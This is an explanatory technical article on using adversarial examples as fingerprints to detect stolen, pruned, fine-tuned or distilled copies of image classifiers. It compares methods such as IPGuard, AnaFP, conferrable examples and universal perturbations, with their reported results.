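# Adversarial examples as fingerprints for tracing unauthorized use of deep learning models

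## What an adversarial fingerprint is and what it can identify

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give an unusual answer. The alteration depends on fine details of the model, and a change computed for one model often has no effect on another. Researchers first studied these inputs as a security flaw and later used them to identify models.

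The owner of a model (the protected model) can compute a set of adversarial examples, record the model's answers, and later send the same inputs to somebody else's model (the suspect model). If the answers agree, the suspect model may be a copy. The inputs and recorded answers form a model fingerprint. An owner can also give each customer a different adversarial example as a credential, called a user fingerprint, and recognize the customer by the response the example produces.

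### How a classifier reaches an answer

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. A neural network that classifies images receives each image as a list of numbers giving the brightness of its pixels. Its layers successively multiply the numbers by weights, add them up and apply a simple function to the sums, until the last one produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Training adjusts the weights until the right class gets the highest score for most of the training images.

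A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A company that sells access to a model through a prediction service may return the whole list of probabilities or only the most probable class.

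If someone alters an image little by little, the logit for the predicted class may fall and the logit for another class rise until the two are equal. Past that point the model's answer switches, and the inputs where this happens form its decision boundary. Two networks trained separately on the same task can agree on nearly every ordinary photograph and still have slightly different boundaries. Ordinary photographs make poor fingerprints because any accurate model classifies them correctly, so agreement on them doesn't show that one model was copied from another. A model's answers to inputs near its boundary are far more specific to that model.

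### Finding the smallest change that switches the answer

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. Let $x$ be the original image, $\delta$ the change to it, $C$ the model's answer and $t$ the wrong class that the attacker wants:

$$\text{minimize } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

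The goal is to find the smallest change that makes the model output $t$ while keeping every pixel's brightness within the allowed range. $D$ measures the size of the change, which can be the number of altered pixels, the straight-line distance between the two images, or the largest change to any single pixel. An example is targeted if it aims at a chosen class, and untargeted if it only has to produce some wrong answer.

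The trouble with this problem is the condition $C(x+\delta)=t$. It either holds or fails, so an algorithm that improves an image step by step gets no hint that it is coming closer. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a quantity that changes smoothly:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$, so $f$ is how far the strongest other class leads the target. Their method minimizes the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times $f$. A very small $c$ leaves the network's answer unchanged, and a very large one makes the change bigger than necessary, so the program looks for a good value by repeatedly halving the range. In their tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and the large ImageNet collection, the method found a targeted example every time. For one ImageNet network, changing the lowest-order bit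 of each pixel was enough, and people can't see a change that small.

The setting $\kappa$ (kappa) matters most for fingerprints. It is the minimum margin by which the target class's score must exceed every other class's score. At $\kappa = 0$, the search can stop as soon as the target class ties for the highest score, which leaves the input right beside the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that another slight change to such an input may restore the original classification. A larger $\kappa$ pushes the input deeper into the target class.

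### Why other models often give a different answer

An input that barely crosses one model's decision boundary often doesn't cross another's. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured this on five well-known ImageNet networks in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Their targeted examples produced the chosen class 100% of the time on the network they were computed for, and between 0% and 4% of the time on the other four. A fingerprint match requires one particular class out of a thousand, not just any error, so these low transfer rates are encouraging.

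Untargeted examples are less specific to one network. When Liu and colleagues allowed fairly large changes to the images, between 61% and 95% of the examples also misled a second network, but very small changes did not transfer well. For one image they examined closely, three related networks even made the same first mistake, labeling an anemone fish as an orange.

Geometry explains much of this. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in any direction one measures. A perturbation that barely crosses one model's boundary may therefore not reach the other's, while a larger one crosses both. Carlini and Wagner saw the same effect when they trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data. The share of examples that also worked on the second model rose steadily with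 $\kappa$ and approached 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. Whether an example transfers depends on how the two boundaries run near that particular input, as *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues formally.

More recent work shows that adversarial examples transfer more often between models that share a design or pretraining. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces and attacked each with two methods. Both methods succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector under attack, but on the other detectors the first averaged 7.21% and the second 19.52%. Because these detectors have only two classes, real and fake, any detector that the image misleads gives the same wrong answer that a fingerprint would have on record. Under the first method, success was about 22 percentage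 points higher when two detectors shared the same network design. Under the second, it was about 21 points higher when they shared the same kind of pretraining, the general training that comes before a model learns its specific task.

That last result means a company could wrongly accuse a competitor of copying. Two companies may start from the same public pretrained network, and their models could then agree on fingerprint inputs even though neither company used the other's work. Adversarial examples are also not always specific to one model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes ten networks of identical design that differed only in the random seed used in training. Universal changes, meaning single alterations meant to work on many images, were about as effective on the other networks as on the ones used to compute them, or slightly less so. A fingerprint designer therefore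 has to look for inputs that do not transfer and check them against independent models, meaning models trained without any access to the protected one.

### How models are taken and altered

*IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), a paper on fingerprints made from inputs near the decision boundary, describes the usual ways a model is stolen. An insider can sell the file of weights to a competitor, or an outsider can reach the machine that stores it through malware or a deceived employee. Either way, the thief has an exact copy. An attacker can also steal a model without breaking in, by sending many inputs to the owner's prediction service and training a new model to imitate the answers. This is called distillation, and the resulting model behaves like the owner's but has none of its weights.

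A thief may alter a stolen model to hide its origin or to make it fit on a phone. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) test the common alterations in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*. Fine-tuning trains the model further, which shifts its weights. Pruning removes the least important weights. Adversarial training mixes adversarial examples into the training data, so it directly threatens a fingerprint built from such examples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives some reason to expect this problem, since it reports that adversarial examples can carry over poorly between models of the same design when only one has been hardened against attack. A thief can also combine alterations, for instance by pruning a model and then fine-tuning it.

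All of these models, from the exact copy to the distilled imitation, count as derived models. The one constraint on the thief is that the altered model must remain accurate enough to be worth stealing.

### A copy, a customer or a change

Owners ask three different things of adversarial examples, and the answers call for different inputs and different access.

A model fingerprint is a set of inputs and the protected model's recorded answers to them, which the owner uses to test whether a suspect model is a copy. The owner needs full access to the protected model to compute the inputs, but almost none to the suspect model. Cao and colleagues use only the class that the suspect model's service returns, without any probabilities. A copy should still give the recorded answers after fine-tuning or pruning (robustness), and independent models should not give them (uniqueness). A match does not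 reveal who leaked the model, since every copy gives the same answers.

An owner can issue user fingerprints to learn which customer is using a model, as in the ActiveGuard scheme. The check runs on the owner's side or in a component distributed with the model. It must use the confidence as well as the class because there may be far more customers than classes. A digit classifier, for example, has only ten classes, while an owner may have thousands of customers. The check also identifies anyone who presents a user fingerprint as the customer it was issued to, so a customer can lend or lose it like a password.

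In a tampering check, everyone agrees on which model should be running. The person checking compares the deployed model's answers with answers recorded from the untouched original. The answers should change as soon as the weights do, a property called fragility, and inputs chosen for it are called sensitive samples. Because their answers change so easily, these inputs are bad at recognizing an altered copy of a model. *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking* (Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, 2017) cites algorithms that detect compression, fine-tuning and planted triggers this way, using only plain queries.

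### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint is read from a finished model, whereas a watermark is put into the model by its owner, who changes the training or the weights. Cao and colleagues object to watermarks for two reasons. Watermarks reduce accuracy (in one case they cite, by 0.5% on an ImageNet model for only 20 marked inputs), and an owner cannot add one to an old model that is no longer practical to retrain.

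Some watermarks also use adversarial examples, which can make them hard to distinguish from fingerprints. The clearest example is frontier stitching, a scheme by Le Merrer and colleagues. The owner alters ordinary images with a fast adversarial method and selects some of them as a secret key. The model misclassifies half of the images in the key and still classifies the other half correctly. The owner then fine-tunes the model until it classifies the whole key correctly. This bends the decision boundary around the images the model had misclassified, while the other half of the key keeps the boundary from moving too far.

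To test a suspect model, the owner submits the key and counts the wrong answers. Le Merrer and colleagues compare this count with what they would expect from an unmarked model if each answer were a coin toss. Such a model would make fewer than 6 mistakes in 20, or fewer than 42 in 100, less than 5% of the time. If the count is that low, the owner concludes that the mark is present.

But real models do not answer at random. The answers in the key are the correct classes, so an accurate unmarked model might give them too. Frontier stitching therefore works only if the altered images mislead unmarked models. In the experiments, the test wrongly flagged some unmarked models when the alterations were small, and these errors disappeared only when the alterations were large. The method thus needs adversarial examples that carry over from one model to another, whereas a fingerprint needs examples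 that do not carry over to unrelated models.

The scheme otherwise worked fairly well, but it was tested only on three small networks that classify handwritten digits. Marking lowered one network's accuracy by an average of 0.4% for a key of 20 and 0.8% for a key of 100, and barely changed another's. One network still gave about 96 of the 100 expected answers after 75% of its weights were removed. Removing half the weights from a network of another type lost 60 of the 100 answers and erased the mark, though accuracy stayed at 98.7%. Le Merrer and colleagues assume that the thief has an exact copy of the file, so their tests do not cover distillation.

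### Measuring how well a fingerprint works

The match rate is the share of fingerprint inputs on which a suspect model gives the recorded answer. The owner chooses a threshold and treats any model that reaches it as a copy. Researchers test this threshold by trying the fingerprint on models whose origin they know. The true positive rate is the share of derived models that reach the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that reach it and would therefore be wrongly identified as copies.

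Suppose a fingerprint has ten inputs. Three derived models match on 9, 7 and 4 of them, and three independent models match on 5, 2 and 1. If the owner flags every model with at least 6 matches, the owner catches two of the three derived models and flags no independent ones, so the true positive rate is 67% and the false positive rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches all three derived models but also flags the independent model with 5 matches, which raises the false positive rate to 33%.

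The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen derived model has a higher match rate than a randomly chosen independent one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the derived model has the higher match rate in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The owner still has to choose a threshold, and even when the AUC is high, the false positive rate at that threshold may be too high for a court to accept.

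How well a fingerprint identifies a stolen model depends on how the thief altered it. Yang and colleagues made 20 altered copies of an image classifier for each type of alteration. Their fingerprints reached an AUC of 1.000 against pruning, 0.979 against fine-tuning and 0.983 against adversarial training, where six competing methods scored between 0.616 and 0.783. Their AUC fell to 0.756 against distillation, and to 0.689 when the model was pruned before being distilled. At 0.756, an innocent model matches the fingerprint better than a distilled copy in roughly one pair out of four. A distilled model learns the original's answers with fresh weights, so its decision boundary need not match the original's in the few places where the fingerprint inputs lie.

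## How far from the decision boundary to place a fingerprint

Altering a stolen model shifts its decision boundary a little, so the model may stop giving the recorded answer for a fingerprint input right beside the boundary. The owner can guard against this by moving the input deeper into the recorded class, but independent models then begin to give the recorded answer too, as Carlini and Wagner's second digit classifier did when κ rose. The designer therefore has to choose an intermediate distance that balances robustness against uniqueness.

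Cao and colleagues saw both failures when they tried two standard attacks as fingerprints for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes. One attack changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, which tends to carry the image well past the boundary. Altered copies matched on 74% to 92% of these inputs, but one independent model matched on 78%, a higher rate than two of the copies had. The other attack moves in very small steps and stops as soon as the network's answer changes, so it ends right beside the boundary. No independent model matched on more than 3% of those inputs, but the match rate for altered copies fell from 99% after light fine-tuning to 9% after heavy pruning.

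The results were less clear on ImageNet, where the most heavily pruned copy matched on none of the one-step inputs while an independent network matched on 32%. A large change to the pixels therefore doesn't by itself put an input safely inside a class.

### IPGuard: one margin for every input

IPGuard lets the owner set the depth directly. The owner picks two classes, $i$ and $j$, takes an image $x$ that the model puts in class $i$, and alters it to minimize

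$$\text{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x)-Z_j(x)+k\big)+\text{ReLU}\big(\max_{t\neq i,j}Z_t(x)-Z_i(x)\big)$$

$Z_i(x)$ is again the logit of class $i$, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The first term reaches zero once the logit of class $j$ exceeds that of class $i$ by at least $k$. The second reaches zero once no class other than $j$ has a higher logit than $i$. When both are zero, the model classifies the input as $j$, and $i$, the class the input came from, has the second-highest logit.

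Suppose $k = 10$ and the owner starts from a photograph of a cat, with logits of 12 for cat, 5 for dog and 2 for ship, and with ship as the target label. The first term is 12 − 2 + 10 = 20 and the second is zero. If the altered image has logits of 15 for ship, 5 for cat and 4 for dog, both terms are zero and the search ends. The stopping rule matters because the formula doesn't penalize overshooting, so raising the ship logit to 40 would also give zero. Cao and colleagues stop at the first zero or after 1,000 steps, though most inputs needed only a few steps.

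The parameter $k$ serves the same purpose as κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack. IPGuard drops their requirement that the change be as small as possible, because a fingerprint doesn't have to go unnoticed. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in a hundred classes, IPGuard's changes were on average about twice as large as theirs (1.29 against 0.64 in straight-line distance), and its search ran more than a hundred times faster.

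Cao and colleagues started from either a training photograph or random noise, and chose $j$ either at random or as the class with the lowest logit for the starting image. Training photographs with the least likely class as $j$ could reach the best scores. The researchers guess that the boundary between an image and the class it least resembles is more specific to one model, but they didn't test this separately.

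They compare settings using their own score, the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves (ARUC). At each match-rate threshold from 0 to 1, they take the share of derived models that reach it and the share of independent models that stay below it, then average the smaller of the two over all thresholds. The ordinary AUC is 1 whenever every derived model has a higher match rate than every independent one, even if the gap is small. The small-step attack reaches an AUC of 1 on CIFAR-10, where the lowest match rate among derived models is 9% and the highest among independent models is 3%. Its ARUC is only 0.59, because the threshold must fall between those two rates to classify every model correctly.

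As $k$ grows from zero, the ARUC first rises and then falls, because copies gain matches faster than independent models at first and more slowly later. On ImageNet, the ARUC had not begun to fall at $k = 200$. A value of $k$ that suits one model is a poor guide for another, because $k$ is a gap between logits and their scale differs between networks.

The table below shows the results for 100 fingerprint inputs, using the best $k$ for each collection. The last two columns give the time needed to compute all 100 inputs.

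| Collection | Match rate, derived models | Match rate, independent models | ARUC | IPGuard | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71–100% (15 models) | 0–9% (80 models) | 0.94 | 38 s | 20,006 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 99–100% (14 models) | 0–2% (80 models) | 1.00 | 250 s | 30,645 s |
| ImageNet | 90–100% (10 models) | 0–1% (10 models) | 0.98 | 7,634 s | 121,956 s |

The derived models came from fine-tuning, retraining and pruning. Fine-tuning, retraining and removing individual weights barely changed the match rate. Removing whole filters, the small pattern detectors of an image network, lowered it more. The 71% match rate came from a CIFAR-10 copy that had lost 7 of every 16 filters in the pruned layers and whose accuracy had dropped from 91% to 88%.

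For each CIFAR dataset, the independent models most likely to look like copies were 50 networks with the same design and training data as the protected model but different random starting weights. None matched the protected model on more than 9% of the fingerprints. Cao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train such networks for ImageNet and used ten public ones with other designs, so the 1% there is weaker evidence of uniqueness.

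IPGuard took about 76 seconds per ImageNet input, while Carlini and Wagner's method took about 20 minutes. For a full set, that is roughly two hours instead of a day and a half. The slower method separated the models just as well, with ARUCs of 0.95, 1.00 and 0.99, so IPGuard's only advantage is speed. This matters to an owner who retrains a model regularly and needs a new fingerprint each time.

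These results somewhat overstate the method's performance. Cao and colleagues chose $k$ using the same models on which they report results, but an owner has to choose it before seeing any suspect model. They also didn't test distillation, which they name as a possible way to evade the fingerprint. In *IrisFP*, Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested IPGuard on a set that included distilled and adversarially trained copies. Its AUC was 0.675 on CIFAR-10 and 0.654 on CIFAR-100, compared with 1 in the original tests, where every copy ranked above every independent model.

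### Other distances set by hand

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Models*, also worry that inputs near the boundary change class when a thief heavily alters the copied model. They take the training samples about which the model is least certain and move them slightly further from the boundary. A scaling factor limits how far the top class's probability may rise, and it has to be set for each task. They use 2 for photographs but 10,000 for a two-class task on brain-wave recordings, where the two probabilities start so close together that a smaller factor would hardly move the sample.

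*MarginFinger* (2024) trains a generative network to produce the fingerprint inputs, with a training penalty that controls their distance from the boundary. The owner needs no additional models for this. The ARUC was 0.186 on CIFAR-10 and 0.153 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, against copies made by fine-tuning, pruning, transfer to a new task and three kinds of imitation through the prediction service. These scores are far below IPGuard's original 0.94, but the imitations make this test much harder. The best earlier method scored only about a fifth as high on the same test.

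Yang and colleagues object that IPGuard and MarginFinger both tune the distance by experiment. Without a theory of how large the distance should be, an owner can't tell whether a particular input is too close, too far away or impossible to fix.

### AnaFP: deriving a range for each input

AnaFP, which Yang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, computes a separate distance for each input. It starts from anchors, which are training samples that the protected model classifies correctly and with high confidence. For image models, the logit of the correct class must exceed every other logit by at least 8. AnaFP uses such images because independent models will usually classify them confidently too. If all the models classify an image as a truck, a small change computed against one network should leave the others' classification unchanged.

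For each anchor $x$, the owner runs Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ at zero to find the smallest change $\delta$ that switches the answer to any other class. The altered image $x+\delta$ lies on the boundary. The owner then multiplies the change by a stretch factor $\tau$ greater than 1:

$$x^* = x + \tau\delta$$

At $\tau = 1$ the input is on the boundary, and at $\tau = 2$ it is twice as far from the original photograph. The fingerprint is $x^*$ and the class the protected model gives it. It remains to find which values of $\tau$ make copies of the protected model give $x^*$ the same class without independent models doing so too.

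Robustness sets the lower bound on a fingerprint's distance from the decision boundary. Let $y$ be the anchor's original class and $y^*$ the new class, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most that any logit at $x^*$ can differ between the protected model and an altered copy. In the worst case, the logit of $y^*$ falls by $\varepsilon$ and that of $y$ rises by $\varepsilon$, so the lead of $y^*$ over $y$ shrinks by $2\varepsilon$. The copy therefore still gives $y^*$ a higher logit than $y$ if the lead in the protected model was more than $2\varepsilon$.

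That lead is zero at the boundary point and grows as the input moves beyond it. The shortest path from the anchor to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which is also the direction in which the lead grows fastest. Let $c$ be that rate of growth (formally, the length of the lead's gradient at the boundary point) and $\|\delta\|$ the straight-line length of the change. The fingerprint lies $(\tau-1)\|\delta\|$ past the boundary, so its lead is about $c(\tau-1)\|\delta\|$, and the requirement becomes

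$$c(\tau-1)\|\delta\| > 2\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau > 1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{c\|\delta\|}$$

Uniqueness sets the upper bound. Let $m$ be the smallest lead that any independent model gives the original class $y$ at the anchor. Let $L$ be the most that an independent model's list of logits can change per unit of distance between the anchor and the fingerprint, which mathematicians call a local Lipschitz constant. The fingerprint is $\tau\|\delta\|$ away from the anchor, so no logit changes by more than $L\tau\|\delta\|$ on the way. If $y$ falls by that much and its closest rival rises by as much, the lead shrinks by twice that amount. The independent model keeps answering $y$, and so fails to match, as long as

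$$m > 2L\tau\|\delta\| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau < \frac{m}{2L\|\delta\|}$$

Together, the two conditions give the permitted range:

$$1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{c\|\delta\|} < \tau < \frac{m}{2L\|\delta\|}$$

In an invented example, an anchor has $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $c = 4$, $\|\delta\| = 0.5$, $m = 6$ and $L = 3$. The lower bound is 1 + 0.6/2 = 1.3 and the upper bound is 6/3 = 2.0. At $\tau = 1.65$, the new class leads by about 1.3 in the protected model and by at least 0.7 in any altered copy. In an independent model, the original class still leads by at least 1.05. If alterations could shift the logits by 1.5 instead of 0.3, the lower bound would rise to 2.5, above the upper bound, and the owner would have to discard the anchor.

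Multiplying the range by $\|\delta\|$ gives the condition for a usable anchor. The distance to the boundary plus a safety distance, $\|\delta\| + 2\varepsilon/c$, must be less than $m/2L$, the distance over which independent models are sure to keep their answer. In the example, the sum is 0.65 and the limit is 1.0, so the anchor is usable. With the larger $\varepsilon$, the sum rises to 1.25 and the anchor fails. A good anchor happens to lie close to the protected model's boundary, at a point where every other model is very confident.

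Neither bound is exact. The lower bound assumes the lead grows linearly past the boundary, which is only approximately true. It also compares only two classes, so a third could overtake both in an altered copy. The upper bound is stricter than necessary, because an independent model that switched to a third class also wouldn't match the fingerprint. The factor of 2 is also larger than necessary. If $L$ limits the change in the whole logit vector, two logits can't both shift by the full amount, so $\sqrt{2}$ is enough. With that factor, the example's upper bound would be about 2.83, and the discarded anchor would be kept.

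$\varepsilon$ also depends on $\tau$, because it is the shift in logits at the fingerprint, and $\tau$ affects where the fingerprint lies. The program tries 500 evenly spaced values of $\tau$ between 1 and the upper bound, measuring $\varepsilon$ and recomputing the lower bound for each. Among the values that satisfy both bounds, it picks the one farthest from its nearer bound. In the example, if $\varepsilon$ stayed at 0.3, that would be the midpoint, 1.65. If no value satisfies both bounds, the program discards the anchor.

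### From a guarantee to an estimate

Yang and colleagues state the theorem as a guarantee that every derived model matches and no independent model does. This requires values of $\varepsilon$, $m$ and $L$ that hold for every copy a thief could make and every model a competitor could train. Nobody can measure such values, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from six derived models, some fine-tuned and some distilled, and six independent models, trained from three random seeds for each of two network designs.

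Even within these pools, combining the smallest margin $m$ with the largest rate of change $L$ may push the upper bound so low that no anchor has a permitted range left. Yang and colleagues therefore keep only $\varepsilon$ at its maximum and use quantiles for $m$ and $L$, which are values that a chosen share of the pool falls below. With both quantiles set to 0.5, $m$ and $L$ are the medians, so roughly half of the independent models in the pool have a smaller margin than the formula assumes, and roughly half change faster.

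They also measure $L$ between the anchor and the boundary point, although the fingerprint lies farther from the anchor. So the formula no longer guarantees anything about a single fingerprint, and the owner relies on having enough fingerprints for the errors to average out.

Yang and colleagues varied the two quantiles and counted how many fingerprints survived:

| Quantile for $m$ | Quantile for $L$ | Usable fingerprints | AUC |
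|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The two strictest settings produce no fingerprints. The next strictest produces 11, which should be the best fingerprints but have the lowest AUC in the table. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small number. With 11 inputs, only 12 match rates are possible, so ties between copies and independent models are likely. The loosest setting produces 1,158 fingerprints, but many of them are poor, and the formula at that setting assumes a margin that about nine in ten of the pool's independent models don't have.

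Yang and colleagues write that the AUC stays above 0.950 at every setting from the medians onward, but they report 0.938 and 0.896 for the last two. The method works across a fairly wide range of settings, though a narrower one than they suggest.

The best setting also differs from task to task. They used the medians for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, 0.4 and 0.6 for a network that classifies proteins, and 0.3 and 0.7 for CIFAR-100. They advise starting with strict quantiles and relaxing them until between 20 and 100 fingerprints remain. This again requires tuning by experiment, but only of two quantiles for the whole collection, and the formula still calculates the distance for each input.

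The size and makeup of the pools matter less. The AUC leveled off once each pool had more than six models. It was still 0.912 when the derived pool held only fine-tuned copies and the independent pool held only networks with the protected model's architecture.

Distillation shows how far the estimate can fall short of the theorem. Yang and colleagues included distilled copies in the pool they used to estimate $\varepsilon$, so the chosen distances should have allowed for them. But on CIFAR-100 the AUC was only 0.596 for new distilled copies, not much better than guessing, compared with 0.930 or higher for every alteration that started from the original weights. A few distilled networks are probably a poor guide to how far the next one's logits will be from the original's.

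### Does the computed distance help?

To test the parts of AnaFP separately, Yang and colleagues first sorted anchors by how far the correct class led in the protected model. On CIFAR-10, anchors with a lead below 2.5 produced no usable fingerprints, those between 2.5 and 5 produced 3, and those above 5 produced 57. The AUC was 0.791 with the 3 fingerprints and 0.958 with the 57. On handwritten digits, the counts were similar at 0, 2 and 85. The upper bound predicts this pattern, since an anchor with a small lead tends to have a small $m$. The gap in AUC is harder to interpret, because any 3 fingerprints would do badly compared with 57.

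They then changed the rule for choosing $\tau$. One variant gave every fingerprint the same gap in probability between its top two classes, similar to IPGuard's single margin. It did worse than AnaFP but better than two variants that put every fingerprint exactly at its lower bound or its upper bound. Two more variants performed closest to AnaFP. They kept only anchors with a permitted range and then chose the value nearest one end of it.

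So the exact position within the range seems to matter fairly little. Much of the benefit may come from discarding anchors that have no permitted range, a step the single-margin variant lacked. Testing a single margin on only the remaining anchors would have shown how much the individual distances add, but Yang and colleagues didn't do this.

AnaFP brings back the search for the smallest change, which IPGuard had dropped to save time, and this search takes up much of the computation. Fingerprinting a mid-sized image network (ResNet-18) took 33 minutes, compared with about one minute for IPGuard. A larger network (ViT-S/16) took almost an hour and a half and used 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faster attack could replace Carlini and Wagner's, but they report no results with one. The method also needs classes with boundaries between them, so it doesn't apply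 to a model that predicts a number, such as a price.

Both IPGuard and AnaFP measure a fingerprint's depth from a single boundary. Geng and colleagues argue that an input can be stable without being deep if it lies near the point where the boundaries of all the classes meet. The protected model then gives one class a moderate probability and spreads the rest almost evenly over the others. With ten classes, a top probability of 40% leaves about 7% for each other class, whereas an input beside a single boundary might have 50% for one class and 45% for the next. Altering the model has to shift the probabilities much further to change its answer for the first input than for the second.

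## Fingerprints built from several models, boundaries or samples

IPGuard computes each input from the protected model alone and compares a suspect model's answer to that input with the recorded answer. Some later methods use dozens of other models to find inputs, some try to capture more of the decision boundary than a single point, and some judge several inputs together. Many of these methods aim to detect copies made by distillation, a task for which inputs near a single boundary work poorly.

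### Conferrable examples

A distilled copy learns from the protected model's answers, including its mistakes, while an independent model learns from the correct labels. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, reasoned that the copy should therefore inherit some of the original's weaknesses, so some adversarial examples should mislead the original and its copies but no other model. They call these examples conferrable.

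To find them, the owner first has to train models of both kinds. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 networks on the protected model's labels and 18 on the correct ones. For an altered image $x$ and a wrong class $t$, they multiply the share of derived models that answer $t$ by the share of independent models that don't:

$$\text{Confer}(x,t) = D(x,t)\,\big(1-I(x,t)\big)$$

Here $D$ and $I$ are the shares of derived and independent models that output $t$. If 17 of the 18 derived models and 2 of the 18 independent ones do so, the score is 0.94 × 0.89, or about 0.84. An image scores zero if all 36 models output $t$ or if none do.

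The score can't guide a search directly because it counts models and so changes in jumps. Carlini and Wagner solved the same problem with their yes-or-no condition in a similar way. Lukas and colleagues average each group's outputs for each class, multiply the derived models' average by one minus the independent models' average, and adjust the image step by step to increase the product for the most promising class. At each step they randomly blank out 30% of the outputs so that the search doesn't depend on a few models. Two further terms push the protected model away from its original answer and keep the derived models' outputs close to the protected model's new answer.

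At the end, the owner keeps only images that score at least 0.95. With 18 models in each group, an image reaches that score only if it misleads every derived model and no independent one.

The separation was much weaker on models that were not used in the search. With the smallest changes to the images, new derived models matched on 85% of the inputs and new independent models on 42%. With the largest changes, the rates were 98% and 75%, so the size of the change involves the same trade-off as distance from the boundary. Even 42% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Lukas and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their fingerprints often pair similar classes, and a network that misclassifies a cat is likely to label it a dog. Networks with the same training data also tend to share vulnerabilities.

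On newly trained copies and independent models, the gap was still wide enough for 100 conferrable examples to reach an AUC of 1.0, while IPGuard reached 0.63. The copies gave the matching answer on 17.6% of IPGuard's inputs, and the independent models did so almost as often, on 16.3%. The conferrable examples also survived fine-tuning, the removal of 80% of the weights, three published methods of copying a model through its prediction service, and copying into a different network design.

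Two kinds of copying removed the fingerprint without reducing accuracy. In the first, the thief distilled the model with adversarial training from the start. The match rate fell to 15%, and the copy classified 89.8% of test images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the original. In the second, the thief took a network already trained on a shrunken version of ImageNet and continued its training on CIFAR-10 images with the protected model's labels. Such a network passes 80% accuracy after one round of training, so it may need too few updates to pick up the original's weak spots. The fingerprint survived this second attack when the thief had only similar images from another collection.

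The other drawback is that the owner must train 36 networks before computing any inputs. *GanFinger* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reduces the work that follows such training. It uses a generator, a network that learns to produce a suitable change for any image, so the owner doesn't have to search anew for every fingerprint. A second network tries to tell the altered images from the originals, so the generator learns to make inconspicuous changes. Generating fingerprints was 6.57 times faster than with an earlier method called MetaFinger, and the ARUC on a collection of 186 networks was 0.175 higher. The owner still needs 20 derived and 20 independent models to train the generator.

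GanFinger also changes the score. Each fingerprint pairs an original image with its altered version. Ren and colleagues take the share of altered images on which the suspect model gives the recorded wrong answer, then subtract the share of originals on which it disagrees with the protected model. A copy that gives the recorded wrong answer on 90% of the altered images and disagrees on 5% of the originals scores 0.85. An independent model with rates of 30% and 12% scores 0.18.

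The pairs make it harder for a dishonest owner to submit ordinary photographs as a fingerprint. Independent networks matched on 87% to 90% of such photographs because the networks were accurate. Under the new score, an altered image counts only if the protected model classifies it differently from the original, so unaltered photographs add nothing to the score.

### Universal perturbations

An ordinary adversarial example depends on the boundary near one image. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a universal perturbation, a single change that switches the model's answer on most images. It has to push images across the boundary in many places, so it reflects the boundary's overall shape. Peng and colleagues compared the universal perturbations of different models on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of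 small pictures of clothing. By their measure, the perturbations of distilled copies differed from the protected model's a third as much as those of independent models did.

The owner can compute a universal perturbation for the protected model and test how the suspect model responds to it, since computing one for the suspect model would require its weights. Peng and colleagues sort the training images into 100 groups by their last-layer representations in the protected model and take one image from each group, which spreads the images over many parts of the boundary. They send each image to the suspect model with and without the perturbation, and the 200 outputs form one fingerprint.

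An encoder network then turns each fingerprint into a short list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists is the score. Peng and colleagues train the encoder on five derived and five independent models, so that the derived models' lists are close to the protected model's list and the independent models' lists are far from it. Because ten models are very few to learn from, Peng and colleagues make 200 versions of each model's fingerprint by swapping in similar images.

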